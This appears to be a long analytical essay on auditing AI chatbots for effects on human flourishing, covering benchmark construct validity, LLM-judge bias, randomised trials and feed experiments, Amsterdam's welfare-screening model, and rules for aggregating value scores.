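OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 28 models in the first round, with 72 overall. Hilliard and colleagues had set 90 as the mark of strong alignment with flourishing, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. It may also be almost out of reach, because the positive weights they print add up to 30.25 but their formula divides by 32.5. A perfect free-text answer would therefore get 93, and one that missed two of the one-point questions would fall below 90.

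### Does it measure flourishing?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Developers often don't check their benchmarks for it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16.0% of the papers tested the benchmark's properties statistically, and 21.7% did not define what they claimed to measure.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark defines its dimensions, but many of its questions have little to do with the definitions. About 69% of the questions are objective, according to the shares that Hilliard and colleagues list, and most of those come from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. One health question is about which hormone links obesity to endometrial cancer, one on meaning is about Kant's view of morality, and one on faith is about the most important prayer in Judaism. A chatbot could answer all three and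 still be no help to someone who is ill, struggling to find meaning or losing their faith. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of questions mainly reflects which datasets were available.

The character results show how much these questions matter. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters, came last overall.

| Character | Llama 3.2 1B | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 9 | 80 |
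| Subjective | 85 | 91 |
| Tangential | 82 | 90 |
| Combined | 40 | 87 |

The models are 6 and 8 points apart on the two components that involve giving advice. If the small model had also scored 80 on the objective questions, its combined score would have been about 82, and the gap would have shrunk from 47 points to 5. Nearly all of o3's lead in "character" therefore comes from multiple-choice questions about which of two short stories describes something morally wrong.

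Those questions look unreliable even as a test of moral knowledge. Each has four options, so guessing should give about 25%, yet eleven of the 28 models scored less than that. GPT-4o mini got 6% and the newer o3-mini 11%, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo got 47%. Something other than ignorance must have lowered the scores, perhaps the awkward format, in which a single option gives the verdict on both stories.

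The free-text grades have the opposite weakness, in that they barely separate good models from bad ones. On the health questions, Llama 3.2 1B got 23% of the objective items right, about what guessing would produce. The judge still gave its health advice 88 out of 100, compared with 92 for o3. The judge probably rewarded a caring tone and a sensible structure and missed the errors, although it is possible for a model with almost no medical knowledge to give excellent advice about joint pain and mood swings. GPT-4o mini, the judge that Hilliard and colleagues name, itself answered only 54% of the objective health questions correctly.

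The judge, GPT-4o mini, comes from the same developer as o3, and Hilliard and colleagues note that research is divided on whether models favour their own family. Favouritism cannot explain much of o3's lead in character, since no judge scores the multiple-choice questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash got a subjective grade of 90, close to o3's 91. A larger concern is that the judge may not distinguish well between better and worse answers. Hilliard and colleagues leave a comparison with human judges to future work, so it is unknown how often an expert would have agreed with these grades.

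Setting negative totals to zero removes another distinction that an auditor needs. An answer that encourages self-harm and a bare "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" both score zero, though a school would treat the first as a reason to withdraw the tutor at once and the second as a nuisance. As a result, a model that refuses too often can end up with the same average as one that is occasionally dangerous.

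The two benchmarks also use different standards of good behaviour. The Flourishing AI Benchmark gives an extra point to an answer that strongly encourages or persuades the user to act in line with the dimension, while some ImpactBench criteria penalise steering the user's decision. If the chatbot firmly told the learner to take the programming course because it would make her financially secure, the answer could gain points on the first benchmark and fail a criterion on the second. An auditor who reported both scores under the heading "supports the user" would be combining two incompatible standards.

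### The same answers under a different judge

Gloo has since revised the benchmark and made a Christian version. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* that a panel of experts in theology, psychology and ethics criticised the original for relying too heavily on objective questions, particularly for faith and character. The developers cut the set from 1,229 questions to 807, and about 57% of those now require free-text answers.

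Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (December 2025) reports the latest published round of the general version. Across 20 leading models, the averages were 84 for relationships, 83 for finances, 80 for health, 74 for meaning and 66 for character. In July, the averages for relationships and meaning were 67 and 56. Gloo attributes the general improvement to better models, but the questions also changed, so the difference between rounds does not measure how much the models improved. Gloo also reports that models now often approach or exceed 90% on the objective questions in some dimensions, so distinctions between models depend mostly on the LLM judges.

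The Christian version gives unusually direct evidence of how such judges work. It uses the same 807 questions and scoring structure as the general version, but the judges play Christian experts and apply definitions that reward biblical grounding and theological coherence. Scores fell by about 17 points on average, and by 31 for faith, though the models' answers had not become any worse. When asked why God allows suffering, one model surveyed several philosophical positions. The judge marked it down for not connecting its answer to core biblical or theological ideas, though a secular expert might have praised the same survey for its balance.

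Skytland and colleagues conclude that current models are not neutral between worldviews and default to a secular outlook. That may be right, but their experiment applies equally to the general version, whose judges play secular experts. On questions of value, any score partly measures agreement with the persona and definitions that the developers wrote for the judge. An auditor can check for this by having judges with several personas grade the same answers. A finding that holds across personas, such as a tutor's habit of writing pupils' essays, should carry more weight with a mixed group of parents than one that appears under only one persona.

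Gloo, which wrote the test, has an interest in the results because it also trains models on Christian content. In the December report, those models scored between 72 and 85 for faith on the Christian version, while no model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above 60. A church might find this comparison useful, but it shows mainly that tuning models towards the outlook a test rewards raises their scores. In the most recent round of the Christian version, from June 2026, Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* reports that none of 36 leading models scored above 78, with averages of 50 for faith, 59 for meaning and 61 for character.

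The judges also decide which answers are relevant to their dimension before grading them. Gloo acknowledges that judges sometimes interpret relevance differently, so two models may be scored on slightly different sets of questions. Part of a small gap between their scores could then come from which questions were counted.

The most demanding test of construct validity would be whether people who use the higher-scoring models fare better. Neither benchmark has been tested this way. Hilliard and colleagues say this would require a study that follows people over time, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe their own criteria as proxies for human impact.

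## Measuring effects on people

To find out whether a chatbot leaves people better off, an auditor has to collect data about the people as well as the chatbot. Suppose a tutoring chatbot does well on a benchmark because it asks for a pupil's own ideas before offering any. One pupil may think hard about the question, another may type "don't know" until the tutor offers ideas, and a third may get the essay from a different chatbot. The tutor treats all three alike, but only the first is likely to learn much. The effect also depends on what pupils would otherwise have done. A mediocre tutor may help a pupil who would have given up, while a good one may harm a pupil if it replaces working through the problems with her father.

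### What an outcome measure needs

To measure a system's effect on people, an auditor needs to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or who use a different version. She should assign people to the groups at random if possible. If pupils choose for themselves whether to use an AI tutor, for example, the keenest may sign up first, and the auditor will then mistake the effect of their keenness for the effect of the tutor.

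An audit also needs to measure effects over time and on more than one outcome. The table gives invented average marks for a year-long trial in which half the pupils had the tutor.

| Measure | With the tutor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided test, September | 50 | 50 |
| Homework during the year | 82 | 65 |
| Unaided test, June | 57 | 60 |
| Unaided test, the following November | 49 | 55 |

A company that looked only at homework would report a gain of 17 points. A school that compared its pupils' unaided marks in September and June would see a rise of 7 points, but the marks of pupils without the tutor rose by 10. The tutor therefore lowered its users' June marks by 3 points, and the gap doubled over the next five months as they forgot more than the other pupils.

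If the pupils with the tutor also slept an hour longer each night, the school might accept their lower marks. It would want to know whether the kinds of pupil who slept longer were also the ones whose marks fell. An auditor can find this out only by recording both results for the same people, which two separate studies would not do.

Pupils also share answers, so some without the tutor may benefit from it or copy from those who have it. The auditor can avoid most of this by assigning whole schools instead of individual pupils. But pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other, so 600 pupils in ten schools give her less information than 600 pupils assigned individually.

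### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week randomised trial by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers varied how people communicated with it (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and what they talked about (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked). This made nine groups of about 109 people.

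The trial measured four outcomes separately: loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. A chatbot could, for example, make someone feel less lonely and also replace her friends.

The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. The first version, from March 2025, had reported that voice and topic made some difference. For example, voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, although the advantage shrank among heavy users.

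In the conversations, both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across conditions. An auditor with only the transcripts could have ranked the nine versions, but the ranking would not have predicted any difference in outcomes that the trial could detect.

Small differences may still exist. With about 327 people in each of the three communication modes, a simple comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people). It would usually miss a difference half that size. Adjusting for each person's starting score improves these odds somewhat.

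Whatever their condition, people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes: they were lonelier, spent less time with other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use. People who trusted the chatbot more or were more attracted to it also showed more dependence and problematic use. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used the chatbot more. A trial could separate these explanations by limiting some participants to a few minutes a day and comparing them with participants who had no limit.

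The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare one kind of chatbot with another but can't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one. If loneliness had fallen equally in all nine groups, nobody could have said whether the chatbots were responsible or whether people would have felt better by the end of the month anyway. Four weeks is also a short time for friendships to change. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, whose product the study examined, so the study was not fully independent.

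### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Social media companies have plenty of data on what people click, but clicks may not show what people want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this on Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in a random order. Each person rated both sets, so differences between people could not explain the results.

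The table gives some of the 26 outcomes, in standard deviations. A positive number means the outcome was higher for the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
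| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. But users liked its selection of tweets only slightly better than the chronological one, and they liked its selection of political tweets less.

One possible remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets each participant had rated highest. The new selection contained less anger and hostility, but hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers also saw fewer tweets from people they disagreed with, which an auditor who measured only satisfaction and overall hostility would have missed. If hearing the other side matters, stated preference is another incomplete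 proxy. When the researchers broke ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostile content without reducing readers' exposure to the other side.

These are people's reactions to single tweets, recorded minutes after they read them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Milli and colleagues contrast their results with a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between the parties two weeks to three months after the experiment began. Reading an angry tweet may briefly make someone think worse of her political opponents without changing her general opinion of them.

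### Reordering feeds on X

Researchers have to change a feed to test whether the change affects people's attitudes after they stop reading it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X without the company's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published a later version in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feed before they saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers treated a post that expressed at least four as harmful to democracy.

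The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the US election campaign, and left the feeds unchanged for the first three. It had two parts, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed such posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, the extension added more of these posts.

Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. The day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer of these posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 points colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their feed, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

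Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with three years or more of change in American attitudes. The comparison helps show their size, but the national change has lasted and nobody knows whether the experimental one did. In short surveys inside the feed, participants reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer of the posts, and about 5 points more when they saw extra ones. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. The change in anger may have passed quickly, but the later survey also used a coarser scale and asked people to recall a whole week.

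The experiment also measured engagement. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect would be small. I find this conclusion less convincing than the results on warmth. People who saw more of the hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group. The trial was too small to distinguish this difference from chance, but it also did not rule out a doubling, which would matter to a company whose revenue depends on activity.

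### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When a resident of Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. In more than half of cases, the investigators find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to do the first screening more fairly and accurately. The model failed, even though few public bodies have tested one so carefully before using it.

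The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, but it did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' journalistic investigation, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives results for the model's first version under several definitions of fairness.

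| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those with nothing to investigate, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those it flagged, what share did it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last definition and non-Dutch applicants worse by the others. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

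The test used real applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants in the training data whose cases had deserved investigation, the city then gave less weight to non-Western people and more to Western people, which closed the gap almost completely. The model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city promised in the Dutch government's algorithm register to decide after a live pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

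In the summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding the cases that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was probably too low, since more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

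Chance may explain part of the difference. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would be a gap of 2.2 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in thirty. A pilot of this size can reveal a large bias but cannot easily rule out a small one.

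The journalists also found a problem that the city had not looked for. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and correcting the bias by nationality widened this gap.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it hard to justify a model with such a bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates had told the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment affected people's basic rights.

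The city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Applicants are better off only if the model was worse than the caseworkers, and the evidence on this is poor. Lighthouse Reports states that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. But the Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot had no proper comparison group.

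The city judged the pilot on bias and accuracy. It had also predicted that the model would save up to 125 people from debt collection, but even a fair and accurate pilot would not have shown whether that happened. To find out, the city would have had to follow applicants' finances for months after the decision.

### Comparing the methods

Auditors can measure effects on people in four main ways. In a randomised trial, researchers recruit people and randomly assign them a system, as MIT and OpenAI did. In a field experiment, like the one on X, researchers change a product that people already use, usually for a randomly chosen group. In a survey panel, they ask the same people the same questions at intervals. Auditors can also analyse the usage logs that a company already keeps.

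| Method | Cost | Delay | What it tends to miss | Values it reaches best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | High | Weeks to years | Ordinary use, and people who would never volunteer | Learning, health, loneliness |
| Field experiment | Moderate for outsiders, low for the company | Days to months | Lasting effects, and what people do elsewhere | Emotions, attitudes, fair treatment |
| Survey panel | Moderate, but continuing | Months to years | Causes, and changes that people don't notice in themselves | Relationships, trust, sense of purpose |
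| Usage logs | Low | Almost none | Everything that happens away from the product | Access, errors, amount of use |

Auditors who start with logs usually do so because logs are cheap and cover everyone. The tutoring company could use them to find the pupils who talk to the tutor after midnight, but it could not tell from the logs whether those pupils were lonely before they started. A panel that began before the tutor was introduced could establish that, and a trial could then test whether a midnight limit helps. Leaving the trial until last lets auditors use the logs and the panel to decide where a trial is worth the expense.

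Whichever method the auditor uses, she shouldn't rely on pupils' own reports of how well they could manage alone. She can measure this better by taking the tutor away for an afternoon and giving the pupils an essay to write. Self-reports are more useful for measuring loneliness, because there the auditor mostly wants to know how a person feels.

People also drop out, and those who leave may be the ones the system has harmed. In the experiment on X, 1,662 people qualified and 1,256 finished, so 24% dropped out in under two weeks. The dropouts did not differ noticeably between the groups, so the losses probably did not distort the comparison much. In a two-year panel, the auditor would have to pay people to stay and try to find out what happened to those who left.

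### People who never use the system

All four methods mostly study users, but an AI system can affect people who never use it. If half a class uses the tutor for homework and the teacher sets harder homework in response, the other half has to do the harder work without the tutor. A pupil whose friends now study with a chatbot loses her study group. In Amsterdam, the data covered only people who applied for welfare, so it left out those who were entitled to it but never applied. Fear of an investigation could have kept some of them from applying, and no error rate would have included them. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find these people instead.

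A comparison group can hide this kind of harm. Suppose a new ranking makes public debate angrier, so that everyone's warmth towards the other party falls by 5 points, and people who use the ranking lose a further 2. Researchers who compare users with non-users will measure an effect of 2 points. The 5-point drop is the same in both groups, so it disappears when they subtract one group's change from the other's.

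Slow effects are hard to measure for a related reason. The longer a system has been in use, the harder it is to find people it hasn't affected to use as a comparison. Milli and colleagues point out that the ranking influences even their chronological baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them. Neither the experiment on X nor the one by Guess and colleagues could measure how publishers and politicians adapt their posts to a new ranking, as they reportedly did on Facebook.

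Vadlamani and colleagues recommend long-term studies by researchers from several disciplines for effects on this scale. One useful design introduces the system in some towns or school districts a year before others and surveys everyone there, including people who don't use it. This captures effects that spread within a town, but not those that spread across a country. The design needs many towns, and the company or government has to agree to the delay. If nobody will agree, an auditor can at least measure loneliness, unaided work and trust in a few places before the system arrives, so that she can make a before-and-after comparison later. That comparison is weak evidence, because other things change as well.

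## Combining the scores or keeping them apart

Once an auditor has a score for each value, someone has to decide what to do when the scores conflict. A school can hire only one tutor, and the best one for learning may not be the best one for independence. An aggregation rule settles such conflicts in advance by combining the scores into a single score, ranking or verdict, but two reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same scores.

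In Hilliard and colleagues' first results from the Flourishing AI Benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini beat Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on six of the seven dimensions but had a lower overall score, 61 to 63.

| | Character | Relationships | Faith | Finance | Happiness | Meaning | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 43 | 69 | 37 | 86 | 72 | 54 | 81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 66 | 35 | 85 | 66 | 52 | 73 |

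### Seven rules

In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are a model's scores on n dimensions, w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1, and t₁ to tₙ are minimum scores.

| Rule | Formula | What a gain on one value can make up for |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ | A loss on any other value, at a fixed rate |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | A proportional loss on any other value: doubling one score offsets halving another |
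| Weakest dimension | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Nothing, since only the lowest score counts |
| Minimum thresholds | Pass if every xᵢ ≥ tᵢ | Nothing, if another score is below its minimum |
| Strict priority | Compare x₁; if it ties, compare x₂; and so on | No loss, however small, on a value higher in the order |
| Pareto comparison | A beats B if A is at least as good on every dimension and better on one | Nothing |
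| Uncombined profile | (x₁, …, xₙ) | Whatever the reader decides |

With equal weights, the weighted sum is an ordinary average, and Llama wins 65.3 to 63.1. Its 37-point lead on Character outweighs o3-mini's six leads, which add up to 22 points. If Character's weight falls from a seventh (about 14%) to below 9%, and the other six dimensions share the rest equally, o3-mini wins.

Hilliard and colleagues combine the scores with the geometric mean, which makes it harder, but not impossible, for a high score in one area to make up for a low one in another. Their claim that a strong score "cannot mask weaknesses in another" area is therefore overstated. For o3-mini, one more point on Faith, its lowest score, would raise its overall score about as much as 2.3 more points on Finance, its highest. At the levels in this table, though, the penalty for imbalance is small. The top model, o3, scored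 43 on Faith and still got 72 overall, compared with a plain average of about 73 across its seven scores. The penalty becomes severe only when a score is near zero. If o3 had scored 1 on Faith, its plain average would have fallen to 67 and its geometric mean to 42.

Under the weakest-dimension rule, o3-mini ranks higher, 37 to 35, based on Faith, the lowest score for both models. The rule protects against a disastrous failure on any value, but here a 2-point difference decides the ranking and a 37-point difference has no effect. Hilliard and colleagues tested each model only once, so the smaller difference may be noise.

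Whether a model passes depends on where the auditor sets the thresholds. If every score must reach 50, both models fail. If every score must reach 36, o3-mini passes and Llama fails by one point on Faith. The auditor can make the thresholds less arbitrary by setting a separate minimum for each score before she sees any results, based on the harm that a lower score would indicate.

Strict priority is the most extreme rule. If Character comes first, Llama ranks highest, and if any other dimension comes first, o3-mini does. With Finance first, o3-mini's one-point lead there outweighs Llama's 37-point lead on Character. The auditor could treat gaps of less than five points as ties, but the ranking can then become circular. If three tutors score 70, 67 and 64 on the first value, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, yet the first beats the third. Later values, used to break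 the ties, can then place the third above the second and the second above the first.

Pareto comparison cannot rank the models, since each is better at something. The uncombined profile does not rank them either, but it shows the reader why the choice is hard.

Dropping a dimension changes several of the results.

| Rule | All seven dimensions | Without Character | Without Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
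| Equal-weight average | Llama, 65.3 to 63.1 | o3-mini, 66.5 to 62.8 | Llama, 70.3 to 67.5 |
| Geometric mean | Llama, 63.0 to 60.5 | o3-mini, 64.1 to 60.5 | Llama, 69.5 to 65.7 |
| Weakest dimension | o3-mini, 37 to 35 | o3-mini, 37 to 35 | Llama, 52 to 43 |
| Minimum of 50 on each | Both fail | Both fail | Only Llama passes |
| Strict priority, Character first | Llama | o3-mini, whichever value is next | Llama |
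| Pareto comparison | Neither | o3-mini | Neither |

Without Character, o3-mini scores higher than Llama on every remaining dimension, so no sensible rule could rank it lower. Without Faith, whose place on the list is disputed, Llama wins under two more rules. Dropping any one of the other five dimensions would not change the winner under any rule.

Llama's lead on Character comes from the unreliable multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios, on which it got 68% and o3-mini got 11%. The models are within two points of each other on the two components that involve giving advice. If o3-mini had got the 25% expected from guessing, its Character score would have been about 57, and the two models would have tied at 63 overall. Readers can't tell from the overall scores that the ranking depends on these questions, but in the profile they would at least see one strange number and could check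 the answers behind it.

### Weights that nobody chose

In an equal-weight average, dimensions whose scores vary more have more influence on the result. Across the 28 models, Character scores ranged from 34 to 87 and Faith scores from 26 to 43, so Character can move a model's average about three times as far as Faith can. An auditor might correct for this by rescaling each dimension so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. Rescaling alone moves o3-mini ahead in the equal-weight average, by about 69 to 67. The rescaled scores also depend on which models are compared, because the worst and best models set the ends of each scale.

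Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, describe how averaging two test scores can reward developers for working on the test where improvement is easier, even when both tests use similar scales.

ImpactBench has the same imbalance between its two halves, because the models differed much more in avoiding undesirable behaviour than in showing desirable behaviour. An average that gave the two halves equal weight would mostly rank the models by how well they avoid undesirable behaviour. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues changed the weights of the 26 source benchmarks and left out each one in turn, the broad groups of models stayed the same, but some models swapped places with their neighbours in the ranking. MIT Media Lab therefore names no best model and leaves readers to concentrate on the areas that matter to them. A school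 could safely use such results to rule out the weakest group, but not to choose between two adjacent models.

If weights matter this much, the people affected could help set them. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) proposes a benchmarking model that combines the preferences of many stakeholders. In this model, an ordinary leaderboard is the special case where developers set every weight. Parents and teachers would still have to agree on how to merge their weights.

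### When the combined score becomes a target

When a company trains its tutor to raise a combined audit score, the aggregation rule becomes the training objective. If the rule includes every value but weighs them wrongly, the objective is a trade-off proxy. Unlike an omitted-value proxy, it always rewards improving one dimension without worsening another. It therefore pushes outcomes towards the Pareto frontier, where no such improvements remain, but it can push them to the wrong part of the frontier.

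Theorem 6.1 of Cross and colleagues shows how bad this can get. It applies when the attainable combinations of values form a bounded set, and both true value and the proxy are continuous and rise with every dimension. A proxy is "η-catastrophic" if, as optimisation gets stronger, expected true value ends up at η or lower, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation. For any η below the best attainable value, an η-catastrophic trade-off proxy exists if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less. This means there is always an objective that rises with every value and leads to the point on the frontier that people like least.

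Suppose a tutor divides each lesson between teaching, a, and entertainment, b, with a + b = 1. Families value the lesson at 2a + b, but the company's objective is a + 2b. Since b = 1 − a, the value to families is 1 + a and the objective is 2 − a. The company maximizes its objective by setting a to zero, so the tutor does no teaching even though teaching has positive weight in the objective. Families get a lesson worth 1 instead of the possible 2. Any weighted sum that gives entertainment even slightly more weight than teaching has the same result.

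The damage depends on the shape of the frontier. If the limit is a² + b² = 1 instead, so that a mixed lesson achieves more in total than a pure one, the same objective leads to a lesson worth 1.79 out of a possible 2.24, and families lose a fifth of the value instead of half. But the theorem implies that some other objective that rises with both values would still eliminate teaching. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and which could sacrifice satisfaction completely.

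In the first version of the lesson, the company's objective also leads to the worst attainable outcome, because the tutor cannot waste time. Cross and colleagues consider such cases possible but unnatural. Usually some attainable outcome is worse on every dimension, and no trade-off proxy leads to it.

Although the theorem shows only that such proxies exist, it gives an auditor a reason to combine a total score with minimum thresholds. If the school requires a to be at least 0.4, the company's objective leads to a lesson of 40% teaching and 60% entertainment, worth 1.4. The threshold doesn't correct the weights, but it reduces the harm they can cause.

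### What Arrow's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Arrow's theorem as proof that no fair way of combining criteria exists. The economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1950, about combining voters' preferences, and it carries over to an audit if each value acts as a voter that ranks the models. With at least two values and three models, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the separate rankings are.
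- If every value ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each value orders A and B, and not on any third model. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single value always determines the overall ranking.

The theorem does not affect the choice between o3-mini and Llama, because there are only two options. A majority vote across the seven dimensions meets all its conditions and favours o3-mini by six to one.

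Majority voting can fail with three or more models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM MMLU, which compares language models on 57 exam subjects. The paper ranks three models on formal logic by accuracy, speed and brevity.

| | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

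GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three criteria, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Whichever model the auditor picks, another model scores better on two of the three.

She could avoid the circle by averaging each model's ranks, but that breaks the independence condition. In the world history results, Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others. Llama 2 was faster than Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Opus down a place on speed, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead overall. In a procurement contest, a vendor might change the order of two leading tutors by entering a third that no school would buy. Gordienko and colleagues found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects and reversals in 44.

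However, the theorem implies only that a rule must fail for some combination of rankings, and the actual combination may cause no trouble. Majority voting works, for example, if an odd number of values rank the models and the models can be arranged in a line so that each value ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. Gordienko and colleagues tested many sets of models and metrics on HELM MMLU and found that majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but only 80.84% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. A list of values should be more like the mixed set, because an auditor tries to avoid entries that measure the same thing.

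When no consistent ranking exists, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting a model that beats every other one or, if there is none, a shortlist, which is the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a machine-learning collection, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a model that beat every other one. All but one of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models. A school may find a shortlist of three tutors and a list of the conflicts between them more useful than a ranking that forces one tutor into first place.

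The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings and ignore the size of the differences, as Zhang and Hardt point out. Adding a third model never changes the average scores of the first two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that a planner who evaluates social alternatives may be justified in using more information than rankings contain. An auditor who uses the size of the differences has to specify how many points of happiness are worth a point of health, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

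An overall ranking based on average scores can also be unstable. Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They measured how much the tasks in each benchmark differed on which models did better, and how far the overall ranking could move after changes that should not matter, such as adding random labels to a task. In both groups, benchmarks with larger differences between tasks were less stable. An auditor who chooses values with little overlap should therefore expect a less stable overall ranking.

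### Values without a common scale

Averaging scores for different values requires an exchange rate between those values, and some philosophers think none exists. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, so there is no fact about how much of one makes up for a given loss of the other. A stronger claim is that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

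A small improvement can test the stronger claim. Suppose a head teacher cannot choose between a tutor that is better for learning and one that is better for friendship. If she regarded them as exactly equal, a slightly lower price for the first would lead her to prefer it. If she still cannot choose, she did not regard them as equal. But she may simply be unsure, and further thought or evidence might settle the matter, so the test does not prove that the values themselves lack a common measure.

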